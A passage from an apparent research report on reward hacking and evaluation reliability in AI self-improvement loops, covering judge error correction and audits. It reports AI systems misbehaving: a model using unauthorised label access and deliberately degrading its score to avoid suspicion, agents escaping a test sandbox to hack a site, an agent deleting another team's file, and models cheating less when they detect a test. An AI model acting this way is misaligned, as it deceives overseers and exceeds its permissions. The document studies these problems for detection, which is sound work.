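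Making the agents criticise their own work, either at random moments or when the public score jumped, cut proxy-only gains on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench, and in some settings it made things worse.

Watching for jumps is also unreliable because a capable model can avoid them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a system card (a developer's safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct labels, and it submitted a deliberately degraded solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

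### What the count misses and what it wrongly includes

Paired scores can't reveal a hack that the truer measure also rewards. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Correct answers stolen this way would be marked correct under any answer key. Held-out benchmarks can also have loopholes. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted past incidents into eight recurring kinds of flaw in agent benchmarks. If the loop's tests and the audit share one of these flaws, exploiting it looks like improvement on both.

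Inspecting what the agent did will catch some of these cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat by writing the expected test answers into their code or editing the test files. It compared three ways of detecting this: held-out tests, a language-model judge, and a check for edited files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection very little. A judge is therefore worth using, but the held-out tests should be kept because they also expose changes that don't help even though the agent didn't cheat.

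The sorting also doesn't depend on the size of each gain. A change that adds 5 points from real improvement and 10 points from hacking raises both scores, so it counts as an improvement.

Noise can cause the opposite mistake, making a real improvement look like a hack. If a change really adds 2 points but the held-out comparison has a standard error of 3, the held-out score will fail to rise about a quarter of the time. Even a change with no effect can end up in the second row. If the noise in the two scores is independent, about 25 of 100 unchanged copies of a model will show proxy-only gains. Running a frozen control, an unchanged copy of the starting model, through the same evaluation shows how many such gains to expect from noise in a particular loop.

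Overfitting is harder to separate from hacking, since both produce changes that work only on the loop's tests. They differ in how the changes work, which the scores don't show.

### 123 rounds without a success

All of these problems occurred in one robotics experiment. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, had coding agents write and revise the skills of a simulated kitchen robot. The target task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about 15 steps. The loop tested a proposed change by first replaying the recorded failure it was meant to fix, then comparing the new version with the old one on fresh scenes and on a task the agents never saw. It ran for 123 rounds over several weeks and kept accepting changes, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

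One of the failures was an exploit. For much of the run, the evaluator judged whether an object was within reach by drawing a sphere around the base of the arm. The robot learned to park so that the object was right on the surface of that sphere. In hundreds of recorded successes, the object's distance from the base was within a millimetre of the stated radius, and the grasps that followed couldn't reach it. Wang doesn't consider this reward hacking in the adversarial sense, because the agent followed instructions that were wrong. It still fits the definition used here, which doesn't depend on intent. It also suggests a simple check that doesn't require a more accurate measure, which is to see whether values cluster at a threshold.

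The agent's method for identifying the top shelf was overfitted. The robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't tell which one was on top, so the agent wrote geometric rules to work it out. These grew to about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. One version passed every test in round 36, then stopped working as the robot's programs and viewpoints changed. The loop had only two recorded scenes of this failure to test against. Over 27 attempts, the agent's fixes always worked on one scene and never worked on the other.

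The fresh-scene trials were also noisy. When Wang re-ran the comparisons where the old and new versions had differed, nearly half of the differences did not reappear.

A better grasping skill from round 118 did win comparisons that held up on repetition, including one on the unseen task. Five more rounds followed without a single success. The reason is that the effect of improving one step depends on all the others:

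gain in task success = chance of reaching the step × gain at the step × chance of finishing after it

Suppose the robot reaches the grasp step in 2% of runs and, when the grasp works, completes the remaining steps 30% of the time. Making the grasp 30 percentage points more reliable then raises task success by only 0.18 percentage points, far too little to detect in the four fridge scenes Wang ran each round. Paired scores that used task completion as the truer measure would wrongly place this change in the second row. Wang recommends starting some trials with the robot already at the changed step, but the experiment didn't test this.

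Task success can also overstate a robot's skill. The robot sometimes succeeded at an easier task, moving an object to the sink, but mostly because it dropped the object and the object happened to fall in.

This was one long run without a control, and people kept intervening. They made 113 repairs to the testing system, about twice the number of changes the loop accepted. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how common each failure is, but it does show that a gain on the proxy alone needs closer examination before anyone calls it reward hacking.

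### Signs that come before the hacking

Paired scores reveal a hack only after it has happened. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for something they could measure earlier. They call it PRIME, a model's ability to recognise that an output fails the task, predict that the evaluator will accept it anyway, and explain how the exploit works.

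In their main experiments, Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model by reinforcement learning. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass tests by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. A complete test suite, not used in training, supplied the true score. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. Programs that scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests but between 0.1 and 0.8 on the complete ones went into a separate category, which keeps most ordinary overfitting out of the hack count.

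The PRIME score comes from testing saved versions of the model from different points in training on the same set of hacked programs. Each version had to say whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what would explain any difference. Two language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The score is the share of programs on which a version got at least 4 on all three questions.

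The abilities appeared one after another, around steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking, meaning hacking in at least 25% of outputs in two evaluations in a row, began around step 164. The combined PRIME score passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier. It also helped predict later hacking in a way that the current hacking rate did not. Among versions that were hacking less than 5% of the time, those with a high score were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score.

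Building the set of hacked programs requires a truer measure and known examples of hacking. A developer who has the complete tests can run them directly instead. In this experiment, the pass rate on those tests peaked near step 100 and then fell, earlier than the PRIME warning. The probe is more useful as a warning where the truer measure is hard to run repeatedly, because it needs that measure only once, to build the set.

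PRIME also measures an ability that a model can have without using. At step 180, the researchers switched a copy of the model to training on the complete tests. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%, while its PRIME score stayed near 0.73. When they switched the reward back, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model is hacking, and a model that rarely hacks may still know how. Closing loopholes one by one didn't solve the problem either, because with two of the three closed, the model moved to the third.

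Reading the model's written reasoning would have missed about a third of the understanding of exploits that the probes revealed. All these results come from coding tasks with known loopholes, and Beigi and colleagues caution that the ability may take a different form elsewhere.

### Following the grader or doing the task

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one that tries to do the task. Both scores rise, and the paired test detects no problem. Højmark and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of model by changing what the model believes about the grader.

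They take two copies of a model and fine-tune each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards some feature *f* and that the developers want the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. Then both do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often *f* appears:

gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants it and the developers don't − rate of *f* when the developers want it and the grader doesn't

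A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference when it conflicts with that of the developers or users. The documents have to describe this conflict, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might adopt it on the assumption that the developers or users share it. The researchers used fine-tuning to instil these beliefs because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

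They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the job only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

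The same trend appeared with harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. It was much weaker or absent when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to whatever they read. The method also detected a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack its tests. On one coding feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original model, gpt-oss-120b, and 86 after the training. The same kind of training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 points to 15.

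The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and the training recipe extensively before the method worked, so a gap near zero on a new model could mean that the model doesn't follow the grader or that the fine-tuning failed. A large gap shows that the model's good behaviour may depend on the grader being right, which is a problem in a loop whose grader is known to be imperfect, but it doesn't show that any particular gain was fake.

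### Why training spreads such traits

The calculation that Ye and Benton used for true quality works for any trait of a model's outputs. If a share *p* of outputs has the trait, a small step of reinforcement learning changes that share in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

A trait present in half of the outputs spreads about 25 times as fast as a trait present in 1% that has the same advantage in reward. This is one reason hacking can stay rare for a long time and then take over within a few dozen steps. A trait that never appears can't spread, because there is nothing to reinforce.

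The advantage in reward also depends on the mix of training tasks. A trick that exploits one test suite helps only on tasks that use that suite. If a developer spreads the same amount of training over 100 kinds of task, the trick raises reward in about one update in 100, while working out what the grader checks can raise it in all of them. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is diverse enough. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a fuller mathematical framework and predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

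If this is right, adding more varied tasks to a loop, the usual remedy for overfitting, could reduce narrow tricks but also encourage the general habit of satisfying the grader. So far this is a theoretical prediction. Researchers could test it by training some copies of a model on few kinds of task and others on many, with equal compute, and comparing their gaps on Højmark's measure.

### How often current models hack

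On December 1, 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of frontier model risks. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The rates below are from that article and InternetUA.

| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
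| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Each scenario is 4% of the test, so a single one could account for the difference between the top three models in the table, but not for the gap between them and the bottom two. Gray Swan uses a broad definition that includes crossing boundaries. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

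Reward-hacking rates from different tests aren't comparable. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from an earlier generation on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates from 0% to 13.9%. Højmark and colleagues note that when the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it recorded its highest cheating rate for any public model on its standard agent set-up. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret test suite.

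A low rate may also mean that the model can tell it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. When one line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% before, 53% after). On a wider set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two tie in Gray Swan's test. The post describes its results as tentative and based on a few days' work. But if they hold up, a published rate is weak evidence of what a model will do in a private loop that doesn't look like a benchmark, and developers will have to measure hacking on their own tasks.

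## How reliable is the learned metric, and how many true labels are needed to correct it?

A developer can test a learned metric by comparing its scores with true labels on a sample of outputs. Several statistics summarise this comparison, but a metric that does well on one of them can still be a poor guide for a self-improvement loop.

Researchers usually measure a reward model's reliability by its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that people or an answer key marked as better. Random guessing gets 50%. When people have scored outputs on a scale, researchers report the correlation between those scores and the metric's, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none.

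A judge can reject correct outputs or accept wrong ones, so measuring its reliability takes two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. The difference, TPR − FPR, is the judge's discrimination, also called Youden's J. A judge that accepts everything has a TPR and an FPR of 1, so its discrimination is zero.

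Many papers report only the agreement rate, the share of outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the true label. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts everything has an agreement rate of 90%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a high rate guarantees little. At 85% agreement, the rate judges reached with experts on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, a judge could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. The judge is only certain to rank two models correctly if their true accuracies differ by more than 30 points.

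A judge can even rank models in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose it grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and a loop produces models that are right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each of those extra correct answers as a mistake, so more accurate models get lower scores, and the loop would seem to be making them worse.

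### What a benchmark score predicts

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, but early evidence was mixed on whether a more accurate reward model produces a better model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, were associated with worse results after RLHF. *RM-Bench* (2024), however, reported that reward models with higher scores on its own benchmark picked better answers in best-of-N sampling on code and maths.

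*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses with one benchmark. Its 1,865 prompts cover six areas, including factuality, maths and safety, and about 70% of them are unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would get 25%. This is stricter than comparing pairs. A reward model that beat each wrong answer 80% of the time, independently, would rank the correct answer first only 51% of the time.

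The benchmark score was a good predictor of how well a reward model performs in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, then used each of 113 reward models to pick one answer per prompt. The average quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score.

A reward model's benchmark score was a poor predictor of how well it worked in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model against 17 different reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and direct preference optimisation on the same preference data raised this to 60.3. Training against reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 always gave about the same result as direct preference optimisation, so the benchmark was useful for identifying bad reward models but not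 for ranking the decent ones. Some reward models with top benchmark scores hardly helped, because they had started from a different base model than the model being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but doesn't guarantee it.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain part of the gap. In Ye and Benton's calculation, the average of true score times proxy advantage sets how fast true quality rises. That average is a covariance, so it splits into three factors:

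correlation of proxy and true scores × spread of true scores × spread of proxy scores

Each spread is a standard deviation over the current model's outputs for a prompt. Accuracy is closely related to the correlation but does not measure the spread of the proxy scores. A reward model could rank every output perfectly while scoring them all between 0.500 and 0.501, and training against it would barely change the model. Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time needed to raise true reward by a fixed amount grows as the inverse cube root of the proxy's variance, so a thousandfold smaller variance means a tenfold longer minimum. They first put all reward models on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten would otherwise raise the variance a hundredfold.

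They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a high-quality reward model's scores as the true reward. Five proxies differed in how much of their training data came from the language model's own outputs. A sixth ranked outputs perfectly, but the researchers had compressed its scores so that they had low variance. Training against the sixth proxy raised true reward much more slowly than training against proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of the model's own outputs correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the proxy's variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the model's own outputs, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial sixth proxy, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In longer runs, true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate proxies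 and could fall because of reward hacking.

In best-of-N sampling, only the ranking of the outputs matters, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. A loop that uses its metric to pick a candidate or filter training data therefore needs accuracy above all. A loop that uses the scores for reinforcement learning also needs the metric to give clearly different scores to the outputs its current model is likely to produce.

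Accuracy also depends on whose outputs the test uses. Razin and colleagues trained one proxy only on other models' outputs and another only on the language model's own. The first ranked 76% of other models' outputs correctly but only 59% of the language model's own, while the second ranked 63% and 66% correctly. A public benchmark would have favoured the first proxy, even though it was worse for training the language model.

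### Measuring again after the loop has run

Even a test on the model's own outputs goes out of date, because the loop changes those outputs. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on older, weaker models' answers to olympiad-style maths problems, then had them grade answers from newer, stronger models. Given one right and one wrong answer, each judge had to pick the right one. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points for all nine combinations of base model and training method. Training on the newer models' answers instead improved accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

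Those newer models had never trained against the judges. In a self-improvement loop, the model trains against the judge, and the judge's errors can grow much faster, as they did when Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts.

In the Amazon project *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), a metric guided a loop well and then stopped doing so. AI agents post-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public logic-puzzle contest. In each of four rounds, eight agents tried different training recipes, and another agent rewrote the search instructions for the next round. The metric was an internal development score rather than a learned judge, but the pattern is the same. The external target was the contest's public leaderboard.

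| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Up to round 2, the internal score tracked the leaderboard score almost perfectly. A straight line through those three points predicts a leaderboard score of about 0.91 for round 3, but the actual score was 0.85. Most of the rise in the internal score came from fitting one visibly weak type of puzzle, equations, where the score went from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82.

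The agents then ran the opposite test by giving equation puzzles less weight in training. The internal score on equations fell, but the leaderboard score didn't get worse. This is better evidence than the stalled leaderboard score alone, because it shows that the internal score on equations could move in either direction without affecting the leaderboard score. The new instructions for round 4 were to try changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle and reweighting them when choosing which saved version of the model to submit. The internal score fell by 4 points and the leaderboard score rose by 1, to within a point of the best human entry.

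People had already written fixed rules for the loop, under which the leaderboard was authoritative and a gap between the two scores was a warning sign. The loop changed strategy by applying those rules successfully, which is useful but less surprising than the discovery Shi and colleagues describe. The leaderboard also guided the search in every round, so it wasn't an audit. The one-point gain in round 4 comes from a single campaign in which noise between training runs was already a problem, so it is harder to trust than the much larger divergence in round 3.

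### From the pass rate to the true rate

An external score shows that a metric has stopped working. With a judge's two error rates, a developer can go further and estimate the true rate of correct answers. The judge accepts a share TPR of the correct answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones, so

pass rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × FPR

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

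*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this correction from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

The judge in the earlier example accepts 60% of answers before a loop and 75% afterwards. If its TPR is 0.9 and its FPR is 0.3 both before and after, the true rate rises from (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% to (0.75 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 75%. The real gain is 25 points, more than the 15 reported. Turning a wrong answer into a correct one raises its chance of acceptance only from 0.3 to 0.9, so the pass rate rises by 0.6 points for each point of real improvement. Even with constant error rates, the amount by which the judge overrates the model changes, from ten points at a true rate of 50% to zero at 75%.

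If the loop has made wrong answers more convincing, the same pass rate means something else.

| FPR after the loop | True rate after the loop | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75% | 25 points |
| 0.4 | 70% | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 0.6 | 50% | none |
| 0.7 | 25% | a loss of 25 points |

At an FPR of 0.6, the model has not improved, and the whole 15-point rise comes from the judge accepting more wrong answers. The estimated true rate also becomes more sensitive to measurement error as the FPR rises. A one-point error in the measured FPR shifts the estimate by 0.4 points at an FPR of 0.3 and by 1.7 points at 0.6.

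Measuring the two rates takes outputs with true labels. Suppose the developer has labels for m₀ wrong outputs and m₁ correct ones, and the judge has scored n outputs in total. Writing p for the pass rate and t for the corrected true rate, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

The first term comes from the limited number of judged outputs, and the other two from the uncertainty in the FPR and the TPR. A developer can easily collect enough judge scores to make the first term negligible. The discrimination is squared in the denominator, so halving it doubles the width of the interval if nothing else changes.

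Labelling 100 wrong and 100 correct outputs before the loop gives a 95% interval of 50% ± 9 points for accuracy. Labelling the same number after the loop, when the metric's false positive rate is 0.6, gives 50% ± 19 points. With all 400 labels, the estimated gain in accuracy is therefore zero ± 21 points.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels, with the same judge, give an interval less than 10 points wide. The pass rate in that example is 30%, which this judge would give a model that is never right, so part of the interval falls below zero and is cut off. Near a true rate of 50%, the same number of labels gives an interval nearly 18 points wide. In their test on human votes between chatbots, which used a tenth of the votes to measure the judge's error rates, the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide. They almost always contained the true value but were too wide to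 detect a typical gain from one round of a loop.

The developer would have got a better estimate here by ignoring the judge. Labelling 200 random outputs and counting the correct ones gives an interval of 50% ± 7 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than counting labels alone. A judge that is equally good at recognising correct and wrong outputs must get more than about 85% of each right, and even then the correction does better only for a range of true rates around 50%. None of the seven judges they tried on the chatbot votes was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

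### Combining many judge scores with a few true labels

The correction does worse than counting because it uses the labels only to measure the judge, and ignores what share of the labelled outputs were correct. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both. It goes as follows:

1. Run the judge on a large number of outputs from the version under test, and take the pass rate.
2. Draw a small random sample of outputs from the same version and get true labels for them. Run the judge on these too.
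3. On the labelled sample, subtract the judge's pass rate from the true rate. The result is an estimate of the correction the judge needs.
4. Add the correction to the pass rate from step 1.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because any error in the judge's average appears in both step 1 and step 3 and cancels. Its variance is

Var(judge score)/N + Var(true label − judge score)/n

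where N is the number of judged outputs and n the number with true labels. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this.

Suppose that after the loop the judge accepts 75% of 10,000 outputs, and the developer labels 200 more. The judge accepts 90 of the 100 that are correct and 60 of the 100 that are wrong. On this sample the true rate is 50% and the pass rate is 75%, so the correction is −25 points and the corrected estimate is 50%. Because the judge is wrong on 70 of the 200, the correction is noisy, and the interval is ± 7.5 points, still slightly wider than the interval from counting the labels alone.

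A tuned version fixes this by giving the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

estimate = true rate in the labelled sample + λ × (pass rate in the large sample − pass rate in the labelled sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the true labels. The best λ is close to the covariance of true labels and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge scores, which is about 0.4 here. If the judge accepted 72% of the labelled sample and 75% of the large one, that would suggest the labelled sample was slightly harder than average, and the estimate would rise by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points. With the best λ, the estimate's variance is never higher than it would be with the labels alone, though a developer has to estimate λ from the data.

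The methods compare as follows when the true rate is 50%, the judge's TPR is 0.9, and the developer has 200 true labels and as many judge scores as needed.

| Method | Interval with FPR 0.3 | Interval with FPR 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction by error rates | ± 8.9 points | ± 18.8 points |
| True labels alone | ± 6.9 points | ± 6.9 points |
| Tuned PPI | ± 5.5 points | ± 6.5 points |

As the judge gets worse, tuned PPI relies more on the true labels, whereas the correction based on error rates becomes unreliable. Tuned PPI is the better choice if a developer can label random outputs from the version under test.

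### How many labels a judge can save

The saving is modest even in the better column of that table. Dorner and colleagues proved that with unlimited judge scores, tuned PPI makes each true label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between judge scores and true labels on the model's outputs. No other unbiased method can beat this with the same kind of data. In the example, ρ² is 0.375 before the loop, so 200 labels do the work of 320. After the FPR has doubled, ρ² is 0.12 and they do the work of 227.

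They then proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the share of outputs the model gets right. In that case, using the judge reduces the number of true labels needed by at most half.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge makes 10 mistakes in grading them. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers, and its mistakes are 10 correct answers that it also rejects. Half of the rejected answers are then correct, and each true label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If any of the 10 mistakes are wrong answers that the judge accepted, each label is worth less.

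The condition fits many self-improvement loops well. A model that judges its own answers is unlikely to grade them more accurately than it produces them, at least when checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. The limit doesn't hold when checking is much easier or there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each true label as useful as up to four labels without a judge. The proof assumes that the developer picks outputs to label at random. Sampling separately from different types of task can help a little, but in Dorner and colleagues' experiments it rarely beat ordinary sampling of the same kind by more than a factor of two.

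In practice, the savings in labels were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, a true label combined with the judge's verdicts was worth less than two true labels alone, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbots on MT-Bench, the value of a label came close to two in some cases but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped, but the value still stayed below two when the model being judged was stronger than the judge.

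The limit applies to measuring a model, not to training it. In training, a judge may still be useful for scoring thousands of outputs that nobody could label. The limit also applies to each version separately. With 200 labels before the loop and 200 after it, tuned PPI in the running example gives a gain of zero ± 8.5 points. Narrowing that to ± 3 points would take about 1,600 labels for each version. Few developers could collect that many in every round, so they would do better to label outputs from the first and last versions and a few in between than to divide the labels among all versions.

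### Reusing old labels

Measuring the judge once and applying the result to every later version takes fewer true labels. Lee and colleagues defend this for the correction by error rates, which stays valid when the new version has a different true rate, provided that the judge's error rates on correct and wrong answers haven't changed. PPI doesn't have this property. In the running example, the judge overrated the original model by 10 points. If its error rates stay the same and the new model is right 75% of the time, the old PPI correction of −10 points would give an estimate of 65%, while correcting with the old error rates would give the true 75%.

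But if the FPR has drifted to 0.6, correcting with the old error rates still gives 75%, when the true figure is 50%. The correction has increased the false gain from 15 points in the raw scores to 25. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any method that shares one set of error rates between models magnifies a mismatch like this in inverse proportion to the discrimination.

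Fiedler found a severe case with real models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a discrimination of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with error rates shared by both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind, so the entire interval was in the wrong direction. With separate error rates, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Tuned PPI with separate labels got the direction right but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, and its interval missed the true value.

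The old and new versions in a loop are usually more alike than Gemma and Qwen, which should make sharing less risky, but the new version has been selected for high scores from the judge. A developer can only check whether the error rates have stayed the same by labeling some of the new version's outputs, and those labels can be used directly for PPI. Old labels are still useful for choosing a judge and for making a first estimate of how many new labels to buy.

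When the error rates are uncertain, a developer can also include them in the estimation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this with a constrained maximum-likelihood method, which can account for a judge being more reliable on some kinds of output than on others.

### What to report

Fiedler recommends that researchers reporting judge-based results state whether the scores are raw or corrected, and by what method. They should also give the number of true labels and state whether these were collected separately for each model. Their confidence intervals should cover uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the test questions, and they should list the sources of randomness included. When comparing two models, they should also report the judge's discrimination on each, and an interval for the difference between them.

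A large difference in discrimination is a strong warning, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing error rates is safe. On maths questions, where the same two models were only 0.3 points apart, the interval for the difference in discrimination included zero. Shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. When discrimination is low or seems to have changed, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable number.

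## Who or what should grade the audit?

True labels are expensive, so many audits use a second language model as the judge instead. Testing on new tasks avoids favoring a model that was selected because it got lucky on the old ones, but the second judge may make the same mistakes as the judge inside the loop. If both overrate confident answers, a model that has only become more confident will score higher on the new tasks too.

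### How much of the bias carries over

Chen and colleagues write b(c) for the systematic part of the loop judge's error on a candidate *c*, and describe the error of the audit's grader as

audit error = λ × b(c) + noise

where λ is the share of the judge's bias that the grader repeats. If the audit uses the same judge in the same way, λ is 1. If the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the judge's, λ is 0. Subtracting the first version's audit score from the last version's gives

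expected audited gain = true gain + λ × [b(final) − b(initial)]

provided that the noise averages zero for every version the loop might keep. Only growth in the bias distorts the gain.

In the running example, the 15-point rise in acceptance could be all bias, or 10 points of real improvement and 5 of bias.

| λ | Audited gain if the true gain is 0 | Audited gain if the true gain is 10 |
|---|---|---|
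| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |

At λ = 0.8, a useless loop and a good one differ by only two points on the audit. Adding tasks doesn't widen that difference. Bias can also accumulate over long runs. If each of 20 accepted changes adds at least half a point of bias, a grader with λ = 0.5 will overstate the gain by at least five points.

λ can also be negative. A grader that marks down whatever the loop's judge overrates will understate the gain and may hide a real one.

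A developer can't infer λ just from knowing which model is the grader. Judges from different companies can share a bias, and the same model may share less of a bias when given a different prompt. To estimate λ, the developer needs a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, such as an answer key.

### Convincing wrong answers

Zhou's experiment with self-judging Qwen3 models had such a key, which never appeared in a prompt or a reward. The main model had 4 billion parameters and trained for two rounds, writing four answers to each of 128 questions per round. Zhou then used the key to grade it on 1,319 new questions from the same set of maths problems, GSM8K. Averaged over three runs, acceptance rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy still did not improve.

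The answers had changed in a way that made even the original judge accept more of the wrong ones. On a subset of 128 questions, an untrained copy of that judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from afterwards. The wrongly accepted answers were neatly laid out solutions with bad arithmetic, and they became shorter on average, so padding doesn't explain the increase.

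A control run suggests that rewarding the judge's verdicts caused the gap between acceptance and accuracy to widen. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded answers that matched the answer key, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap moved by less than 1 point. In the matching comparison, rewarding the judge's verdicts raised acceptance by 14 points and left accuracy flat.

The size of the gap depends on how many wrong answers there are to accept:

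gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × (1 − TPR) ≤ 1 − accuracy

The finding is how close training came to a 100% acceptance rate, which is the upper limit for any judge.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
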